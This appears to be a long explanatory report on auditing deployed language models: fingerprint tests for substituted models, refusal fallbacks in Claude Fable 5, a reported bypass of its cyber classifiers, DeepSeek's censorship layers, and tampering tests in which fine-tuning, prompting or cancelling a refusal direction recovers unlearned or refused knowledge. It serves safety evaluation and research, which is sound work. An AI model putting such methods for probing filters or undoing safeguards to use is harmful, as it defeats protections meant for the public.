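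*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test, which asks a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. An audit sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test on each question gives a p-value, and the auditor combines the five into one. The team tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost under five cents an audit.

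The test also flags changes when the model hasn't been substituted. When the team told DeepSeek's Flash model to answer in lower case or in JSON, a structured data format, the test rejected it in at least 99% of audits. A rejection therefore means that something about the service differs from the reference, which could be the model, the system prompt or another setting.

The questions are also too harmless to trigger most safety fallbacks. A service that sends only virology questions to a weaker model would pass, because a request to pick a colour wouldn't set off its filter. Gao and colleagues' method lets auditors choose their own prompts, so they could use ones close to the filtered subject. They would still need a trusted copy of the model without the filter, and for a closed model only the developer has one.

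These tests are most useful for resold access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints they checked, 11 failed a fingerprint test. Harmfulness scores ranged from somewhat below the official service's to nearly twice as high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed test doesn't prove which model was running. Still, a researcher who measures refusals through a reseller may well be describing another model's safeguards.

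### From a signal to a probability

A tester can put numbers on a signal's strength. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the recipe for Orrel green, the invented dye, and a refusal arrives instantly with a category code. All the numbers in this example are invented. Beforehand, the tester considers a filter, refusal training and absent knowledge equally likely to be the cause of a refusal. The tester judges that this kind of reply has a probability of 0.90 under a filter, 0.05 under refusal training and 0.02 under absent knowledge. Because the starting odds are equal, the filter's new probability is its share of the total:

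0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 0.93

This assumes that the developer isn't imitating a filter. But a developer could easily attach a category code to a trained refusal, and might do so to give customers one consistent format. Let *q* be the chance that a developer without a filter does this and makes the reply as likely as it would be under a real filter. The likelihood under refusal training is then 0.05 × (1 − *q*) + 0.90 × *q*, and the likelihood under absent knowledge changes in the same way.

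| Chance of imitation (*q*) | Probability of a filter |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

At 100%, the tester is back to the starting odds. Asking again doesn't help much either, because a developer who imitates the code once will presumably do so every time. A second identical refusal would raise the original 0.93 to more than 0.99 if it counted as independent evidence.

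Writing out the correct recipe and then deleting it is a signal that is much harder to fake, because a model that never learned the recipe could hardly have produced it without a search tool.

### Why queries can't prove absence

Even a probability of 0.93 only concerns what produced the reply. The model behind the filter may know the recipe, may have been trained to refuse, or may never have seen the recipe. The tester would get the same instant refusal in all three cases, because the question never reaches the model.

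The same problem remains without a filter. If two systems give the same replies, with the same probabilities, to every possible question, a tester can't tell them apart by asking questions, however different they are inside. In practice a tester can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so systems that don't match perfectly can still look the same. A tester can confirm an ability by getting one correct recipe, but can't rule it out even after a thousand failures.

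### Should a filter announce itself?

Visible blocking helps attackers as well as auditors. If every block comes with a code, an attacker can vary a request, see which versions get through, and gradually map the filter's boundary. Anthropic tries to make this expensive by charging for refusals in three categories, including biology, even when the model has produced no output. It says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but honest auditors pay them too. Cyber refusals that come before any output are free, apparently because that classifier blocks harmless requests more often.

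If a service hides its blocking, attackers and everyone else lose the feedback that shows which requests were blocked. Anthropic's first safeguard against helping with AI development in Fable 5 worked this way. On a benchmark, a safeguard like that will look like a lack of ability. Attackers may still recover some of the feedback by checking whether the help works, which is fairly easy with code.

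For most products, it seems better to tell users when a filter blocks a request, provided that the developer gives only a broad category of reason and keeps the exact thresholds private. This weakens security somewhat, because attackers still learn which requests fail. The developer can limit that harm by charging for refusals, capping the number of attempts and banning accounts that keep probing, but an auditor has no comparable way to make up for a filter that acts invisibly.

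## Comparing releases and surfaces of the same model

In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-sentence with an error whenever it tried to write the name "David Mayer", and it did the same with a few other names. Benj Edwards reported in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) that OpenAI's models did not produce the error when used through the API. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Even without that statement, outsiders could tell that the fault was in the ChatGPT app, because the error disappeared when they used the API instead.

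Anyone with two ways of reaching a model can run this kind of comparison. The tester keeps the model's weights the same, changes what surrounds them, and attributes any difference in behaviour to the surroundings. Write S(*w*, *a*) for the score of weights *w* in surroundings *a*. The effect of moving from surroundings *b* to surroundings *a* is then S(*w*, *a*) − S(*w*, *b*). But if the service with surroundings *b* is really running other weights, *v*, the tester measures this instead:

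S(*w*, *a*) − S(*v*, *b*) = [S(*w*, *a*) − S(*w*, *b*)] + [S(*w*, *b*) − S(*v*, *b*)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the surroundings and the right-hand bracket is the difference between the two models, but the tester sees only their sum.

The method assumes that the weights are the same, which outsiders usually can't check. Sometimes this hardly matters. For example, a slightly different version of the model behind the API wouldn't explain why ChatGPT stopped mid-reply at one man's name. It matters much more when two services differ by a few points on a benchmark.

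### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 make a good test case because their developer, Anthropic, says in the system card that they are two configurations of one model, with "the same underlying model weights". Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. In its launch post, Anthropic also promised some biology researchers a third configuration, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on.

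Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request and the user gets a notice. The API returns no answer unless the developer has turned on this fallback. The same classifier can therefore produce different results on the two surfaces.

Anthropic's own benchmark results, in per cent, show the effect of these safeguards on ordinary work:

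| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Fable scores almost the same as Mythos while Opus scores 11 points lower, so Fable must have done nearly all the work itself. On Terminal-Bench, Fable is 3.7 points behind Mythos, and Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal, after which Opus took over for the rest of the task. If those trials account for the whole gap, they scored about 18 points lower than Mythos would have (3.7 / 0.209). That is surprisingly large, since Opus is only 5.3 points behind Mythos on the full test. Opus may be unusually weak on the flagged tasks, or it may be hard to take over a half-finished job. The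 benchmark has only 89 tasks, so some of the gap may also be luck.

Anthropic turned the fallback off for tasks clearly within a blocked subject. With it off, Fable made no progress on the cyber tests. Anthropic didn't give Fable a separate score on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because Fable's cyber classifiers block that kind of work.

### Working out who answered

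Outsiders couldn't repeat these comparisons because they couldn't use Mythos. But they could run Fable with the fallback on, count the refusals as failures, and see how far the score fell.

Fable's score fell most sharply on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from the independent testing company Vals AI, gives a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the score dropped to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. That moved Fable from second place to 94th.

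If both scores describe the same answers, they divide the questions into three groups:

- Fable answered 55.56% correctly.
- Opus answered 37.62% correctly (93.18 − 55.56).
- One or the other got the remaining 6.82% wrong.

Fable refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The higher figure assumes that Opus made all the mistakes. Opus produced about two in five of the correct answers credited to "Fable 5".

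Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 scored 92.42% on its own, which allows a narrower estimate. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions that Fable refused, then Fable refused about 40.7% of the test and got 93.7% of the other questions right. That accuracy is very close to the 94.1% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5, which had to answer every question.

The Mythos score also shows that Mythos could answer most of the questions Fable refused. If Fable refused 37.6% of the questions and Mythos got all the others right, Mythos would still need to get about 84% of the refused ones right to reach 94.1%. A higher refusal rate would raise the 84%. If the two models share their weights, and Anthropic and Vals AI ran the test in much the same way, then Fable's weights could also answer most of the refused questions, and a deployment-time filter was blocking the answers.

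Someone who saw only the 93.18% couldn't tell whether Fable had answered any of the questions, because that score is less than one point above the score for Opus alone and Vals AI gives a margin of about two points for each. Anthropic also considers GPQA Diamond too easy for current models and plans to stop reporting it.

GPQA is also an extreme case. On the Vals Index, Vals AI's overall measure of economically useful work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The company found that the fallback mainly affected GPQA, Terminal-Bench and two general tests of academic knowledge. It also reported refusal rates close to 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

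Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, evaluated Fable before launch with the fallback on. It recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions. Anthropic's figure of under 5% was a share of ordinary users' sessions, which include fewer chemistry questions than benchmarks do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, Fable fell back to Opus on 9% of tasks but still scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus. Since Opus answered those 9% for both, Fable's lead must have come entirely from the other 91%, where it was nearly eight points.

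#### When the model changes halfway through

It is harder to tell which model answered when a task takes hours. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from jobs that professionals had already completed. The model works on a remote computer, and a script then grades the files it leaves behind, but the script cannot identify which model made them.

On this benchmark, evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable switched to Opus partway through and recorded the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who didn't search the log would have credited Fable with Opus's results. Tasks that Fable completed alone had a pass rate of 22.8%, against 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These pass rates don't quite match the reported refusal rate. If 35% of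 tasks had been diverted, the combined rate would be about 21.0%, and a rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were. The evaluators may have used different sets of tasks to calculate the refusal and pass rates.

Even if the figures were consistent, the difference between 22.8% and 17.6% wouldn't measure how much the safeguard lowered performance. The classifier's flags determined the two groups, and the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable had completed alone and 24.0% overall, so for that model at least, the flagged tasks weren't noticeably harder.

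The same problem came up in September with Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the biggest effect on SRE Bench (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), where the fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help, or 60 tasks solved, 32 of them with help. It was 10.69% when assisted tasks counted as failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, only 23 of 267 tasks needed help, and counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%.

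LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the analysis had begun. The model had typically run four commands by then, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a file in a format used for single-cell data. The question alone evidently didn't trigger these refusals, so something the model encountered during the work probably did. A tester who judges a filter only by the questions it blocks would miss such triggers.

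Some evaluators couldn't test the service at all. For its Mythos-class models, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, which it says it does to investigate attacks on its safeguards. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to send its private questions on those terms.

### The safeguard that gave no notice

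All of these calculations depend on knowing when the fallback happened. For one subject, Anthropic at first chose not to tell anyone.

In the launch post, Anthropic listed three areas covered by classifiers and promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to a different model. The system card described a hidden safeguard in a fourth area, "frontier LLM development", which includes building the software and chips used to train the largest models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original text, which says that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not hand over to a different model. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

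Outsiders learned of this because Anthropic disclosed it, and they would have had very little chance of discovering it by testing. At a rate of 0.03%, a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had a 26% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, and the reply wouldn't have shown that it was active. A tester who deliberately asked about training large models could have
 seen that Fable did worse than expected only by comparing it with Mythos, which the tester couldn't use.

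The safeguard also weakened the claim that Fable and Mythos had the same weights. One method Anthropic named, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, adds a small set of trained numbers to a model without changing the original weights. Anthropic later called the safeguard "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The stored weights may well have been identical, but a flagged user could have been talking to something that behaved like a different model. Anthropic says early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning, and that it dealt with the resulting signs of distress in the model before launch. When comparing surfaces, "same weights" therefore has to mean that every request uses the same weights, with no steering or add-ons.

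The reaction was swift and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics including researchers who build open models and a former White House adviser, who called it "secret sabotage". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that AI safety researchers couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. It also points out that users can't report false alarms they never see, and that Anthropic could have widened the safeguard later without anyone being able to tell.

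By 11 June, about 48 hours after the launch, Anthropic had apologised, announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and rewritten the system card. The change reached users over the following days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", it wrote, and making them robust takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be aimed more narrowly, so it could release Fable quickly with few false alarms. It now called that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

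The explanation is believable, but Anthropic acknowledged to Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported a switch to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. This is only an anecdote, but the reader could report it because the new safeguard notified the user.

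Anthropic's reasoning leaves it unclear why the company made the cyber safeguard visible from the start. If hidden safeguards are harder to probe, the case for hiding them looks stronger in cybersecurity, where Anthropic expects determined attackers, than in AI development.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

The next episode concerned the cyber classifiers. On the evening of 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

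The government cited its national security powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later named the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

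A government would understandably worry about this. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, and that Fable was the same model. It relied mainly on classifiers, along with some training to refuse, to keep the public from using those abilities for cyber work. If a bypass had worked broadly, anyone with an account could have used them. A bypass would have been much less alarming if the weights had lacked those abilities.

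Anthropic says this bypass was minor. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argues that the researchers had only got into a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. It also argues that recalling a commercial model over a narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases if this were the general standard.

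The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the behaviour in the report wasn't dangerous in itself. It is weaker evidence about how much further the same method could have gone, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic adds that government testers tried the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The testers were judging the safeguards as a whole, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they shared its view of this particular bypass.

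The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

#### What changed between June and July

The relaunch was a natural experiment for outsiders, because the same service had run under one name with two different filters. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, had scores from before and after it.

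| Test, success on a single attempt | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| – building and connecting systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| – debugging from a live system's records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents (office and professional tasks) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports the June score with a margin of about six points either way. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Mercor blames the new classifier for the fall. The results fit that explanation, because debugging, which Anthropic had warned about, accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall, while scores on the office tasks barely moved. If Anthropic had weakened the model in general, those scores should have fallen too.

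The size of the fall is harder to explain. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks fell back. Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall. If it does about as well on the debugging half, the new classifier would have had to divert nearly four-fifths of the debugging tasks to cause a 19-point fall. That is possible, but it may have diverted fewer if Opus is worse at debugging than its average suggests, or if handing over a task halfway damages the work. Outsiders also can't rule out a change to the weights. Anthropic describes a new classifier and no change to the model, but it doesn't explicitly say that it left the weights alone.

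Whatever the exact cause, Anthropic changed the behaviour of a widely used model in under three weeks, apparently without retraining it. Creating or repairing a gap in pretraining data would have taken far longer. Such quick changes also make test results go out of date. Someone who relied on Mercor's June score in July would have overestimated the service's debugging score by almost 20 points, even though it was still called Fable 5. Anthropic could loosen a classifier as quickly as it tightened this one.

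The comparison is also weaker between versions. Anthropic kept the two-name arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a tester with access to both could still compare them. But Anthropic changed the model between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so a difference in their refusals could come from training, filters or both.

### DeepSeek's two layers

Outsiders can make better comparisons when they can download the weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model both in a free app and as open weights. Zeyi Yang of *Wired* (2025) put politically sensitive questions to R1 in DeepSeek's app, on the servers of the hosting company Together AI, and on one of the magazine's computers.

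In the app, R1 sometimes wrote a substantial answer, which the app then replaced with a stock apology. This didn't happen outside the app, so that layer of censorship was a filter in DeepSeek's product. Copies outside the app still avoided some subjects and tended to repeat the Chinese government's position. The copy on the magazine's computer had no contact with DeepSeek's servers, so this second layer had to come from the weights.

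Naseh and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at this layer in *R1dacted*. They collected questions that R1 refused when run locally but that other models answered. This comparison rules out the most benign explanation, that any language model would refuse such questions, but it can't isolate a single cause. The researchers concluded that the refusals probably came from choices DeepSeek made in training.

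The search company Perplexity then trained R1 further on answers about subjects censored in China and published the result as R1 1776, which answered questions that the original had refused. So further training could remove the censorship in the weights. But Perplexity's training text included facts about these subjects, so the result doesn't prove that R1 already knew all of those facts and only needed to be made willing to discuss them.

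DeepSeek's app had a censorship filter, but the downloaded model also censored its answers. A person who tried only the app might have concluded that downloading the model would remove the censorship, and one who tried only the download would have missed the filter. Nobody outside DeepSeek could confirm that the app ran exactly the published weights, which is the usual weakness of this method. The comparison partly avoids that problem because the tester knew for certain which weights were on the local machine, so any censorship there couldn't have come from DeepSeek's app.

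### A dispute over which surface counts

Developers can also cite differences between surfaces in their own defense. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, as were one in three of Claude's.

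Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This objection is reasonable in principle, because a test through the API can easily make the consumer product look worse than it is, as Anthropic's tests with and without its chat site's system prompt showed.

The nonprofit, however, said it got comparable results on the web. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors, because voters using the website would have received similar mistakes with the safeguards on. Anthropic's objection to the method would then be correct but make little difference to the finding. To settle this, the testers would have to ask both surfaces the same questions on the same days and publish both error rates. Anthropic could help by stating which of its election safeguards run on each surface. It operates them and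 should know whether they were active, but it said only that they "may have been inactive."

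## Testing the weights for suppressed abilities

Perplexity's retraining of R1 couldn't show how much of the information was already in the model, because the new training text supplied some of it. Researchers who have a model's weights can run a more careful experiment called a tampering test. They change the weights, or the model's internal activity as it runs, and see whether a missing ability comes back.

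A suppressed ability usually returns after a little training, while an absent one has to be learned from the training text. How quickly the ability appears is therefore evidence of whether it was suppressed or absent.

### Recovery curves

A tester trains the model a little, measures its score, trains it some more and measures again. A plot of the score against the amount of training is a recovery curve. On its own the curve is hard to interpret, because a model might learn a short dye recipe from scratch very quickly. The tester also needs a comparison model, as similar as possible except that it never had the ability, and has to train both on the same text. The two curves then give a simple measure:

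recovery ratio = steps the tested model needs to reach a set score / steps the comparison model needs to reach it

A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. Suppose a comparison model that was never trained on the recipe for Orrel green needs 2,000 steps to answer 60% of questions about it correctly (all these numbers are invented). A model that needs only 40 steps has a ratio of 0.02 and very probably had already learned the recipe. A model that needs 1,900 steps has a ratio of 0.95, which suggests it had never learned the recipe. A ratio of 0.5 is ambiguous, since a model that had learned only some general dye chemistry might also learn the recipe faster.

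Jain, Kirk and colleagues published the data for an early curve of this kind in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They pretrained small language models on children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Their comparison model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for that model and for one of the six fine-tuned models, chosen because it started from the same score.

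| | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then fine-tuned not to write them | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

If the set score is 81%, the ratio is 300 / 3,000, or 0.1. This figure is rough because the fine-tuned model reached 81% somewhere between 30 and 300 steps, and the comparison model somewhere between 300 and 3,000, so the true ratio could be anything from 0.01 to nearly 1. The scores also fluctuated, with another fine-tuned model falling from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300. The direction of the result is more reliable than the ratio, since all six fine-tuned models scored higher than the comparison model at both 30 and 300 steps.

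*TamperTest*, a more recent framework for testing open-weight models, also tracks a model throughout retraining and summarises the resulting curve in one number, the tamper resistance integral. This number is useful for comparing defences, but it can't by itself show that an ability was absent, because a model may be hard to retrain for reasons unrelated to the knowledge stored in its weights.

Most outsiders can't calculate the ratio for a real model, because they would need a second version that the developer had pretrained without the material. O'Brien and colleagues built such pairs themselves, which is expensive. Other researchers have had to find controls that work with a single model.

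### The wrapper

Researchers noticed early that post-training was easy to undo. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and found that as few as ten examples could weaken its refusals. Ten examples were too few to have taught GPT-3.5 much about the subjects it then discussed. Che, Casper and colleagues cite this result as a starting point for their own work in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025).

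Jain and colleagues offered an explanation later that year. They pretrained a small model mainly to count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one. It seems to have done something like that, because when the team removed 5 to 15 of its neurons, it went back to counting *a*. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a "wrapper" around an ability that stays largely unchanged.

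If refusal training is also a wrapper, people could accidentally damage it when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated task. But the evidence for wrappers comes from very small models, and more aggressive fine-tuning sometimes also changed the underlying ability.

### Reversing unlearning

Unlearning is the hardest case for this explanation because it is meant to remove knowledge, not just discourage the model from using it. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They saved copies at different stages and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They tested these on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

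The original model scored 70%. After unlearning, the best model from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%. The team then tried 11 ways to recover the knowledge. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the weights or internal activity. The best prompts got none of the eight models above 39%, whereas tampering brought seven of them back to between 57% and 71%. No retraining run took more than 16 steps, and a single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

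The eighth model, which used Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), reached only 36%. TAR was the only method that withstood most of the retraining, but the model could barely write coherent text afterwards, so a developer could hardly offer it as a safe version of Llama 3.

These results also matter to people who can only send prompts, because the worst answer they find is only a lower limit on what the model can do. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt. The UK AI Security Institute then tried private prompting methods that the rest of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well for 60 models. A tampering test can therefore give a more cautious estimate of what clever users might eventually extract. Che and colleagues tested unlearning on only one family of models, so the exact counts may not carry over to other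 families.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning differs from ordinary refusal training. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with a model trained to decline the same biology questions. To prevent refusals from affecting the scores, they took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

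| | Original model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked normally | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After training on ten examples without the removed material | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| With one internal pattern per layer cancelled | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Best answer read from inside the model | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

On this evidence, RMU suppressed the knowledge less durably than refusal training did. With 1,000 examples instead of ten, all three models recovered fully. So if a company reports having "unlearned" a subject, someone with the weights could probably reverse that safeguard, at least if the company used a method like these.

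Some unlearned knowledge comes back without tampering. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and one other method and found that simple rewording, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, studied open-weight models that developers had specially protected against harmful fine-tuning. Known techniques that involved no fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from under 10% to between 16% and 96%. These defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour, but much of the knowledge is already there from pretraining. Answering a harmful request takes less expertise than passing a biology test, however, so this second finding is mainly about the models' willingness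 to answer.

### Ruling out fresh learning

The main objection to retraining experiments is that the new text may teach the model the ability from scratch. Che and colleagues retrained their models on biology papers, including some from the material they had tried to remove. It would be surprising if 16 steps of retraining taught a model that much biology, but their experiment had no comparison model that could rule this out.

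Testers can avoid the problem by retraining the model on text that doesn't contain the suppressed information. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such text shouldn't bring back information the model has really lost. They applied this test to TAR and to RepNoise, a defence meant to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its score on hazardous biology after training on text that TAR's makers had chosen as safe to keep.

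However, it can be hard to say what counts as unrelated. The ten examples in Łucki's experiment came from material the model was supposed to retain, which included general biology. A model might conceivably work out some answers from general biology, but hardly from ten examples.

#### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a stricter control in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They have a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If its score on the held-out facts goes up, the retraining can't have taught it those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

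If the town had a dyers' order book, a tester could retrain the model on 400 customers' orders and ask about 100 others. The same test wouldn't work for the recipe for Orrel green, because a single recipe doesn't divide into unrelated facts.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *θ* the model's weights after training, and *U* the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information if

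*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the World Health Organization had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so they use a substitute:

recovery rate = unlearned model's score on the held-out facts after retraining / original model's score on them after the same retraining

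Researchers tried three unlearning methods on historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous subjects, each time using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. This is slightly too high because the formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 90% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery rate would mean it had regained about 83% of its advantage over guessing. By either measure, most of the information was still there.

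Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts they had planted themselves. They invented people with random birthdays, fine-tuned the model on the birthdays and then had it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. As a check, they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it got at most 31.2% of the held-out ones right. So retraining on some birthdays taught the model almost nothing about the others, and the test can distinguish a model that has a fact from one that doesn't.

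Deeb and Roger therefore warn developers that an unlearning method that seems to work in tests on freshly planted facts may only hide what the model learned in pretraining. They used just one set of planted facts, though, so the difference between the two cases needs more study.

They also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew a model had. They taught a model the birthdays by training one half of its layers, then trained only the other half to hide some of them. Its score on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

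The method suits separate facts but not skills like programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it could also miss knowledge if a model hid each fact in a different way, because undoing some of the hiding wouldn't undo the rest.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can alter the model's activity while it runs instead of retraining it. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the source of a recovered answer is much less in doubt.

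At each layer, a model's activity is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across that list. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal depends largely on a single direction. When researchers cancel it, the model answers requests it would otherwise have refused, and its other abilities barely change. One direction is too simple to contain the answers, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already. A refusal that disappears this way is therefore good evidence that an ability was suppressed.

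Łucki and colleagues looked for similar directions in their unlearned models, one for each layer. Cancelling them raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. So RMU had made the biology knowledge inaccessible without removing it.

The same team also tried to read answers directly from the model's intermediate layers. Accuracy was 31.8% for the RMU model, which is close to guessing, and 48.2% for the model with refusal training. A tester relying on this result would have concluded that RMU removed the knowledge more thoroughly than refusal training did, but other tests recovered more of it from the RMU model than from any other. Hong, Yu and colleagues argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that testers should look for leftover knowledge in the weights because tests of behaviour can miss it. That is good advice,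 but a search inside the model can also miss knowledge that is still there.

Cancelling a direction can also fail because the tester has picked the wrong one. The LessWrong forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* guarded against this by confirming that a direction controlled refusals before using it to look for unlearned knowledge.

#### Safety training that begins in pretraining

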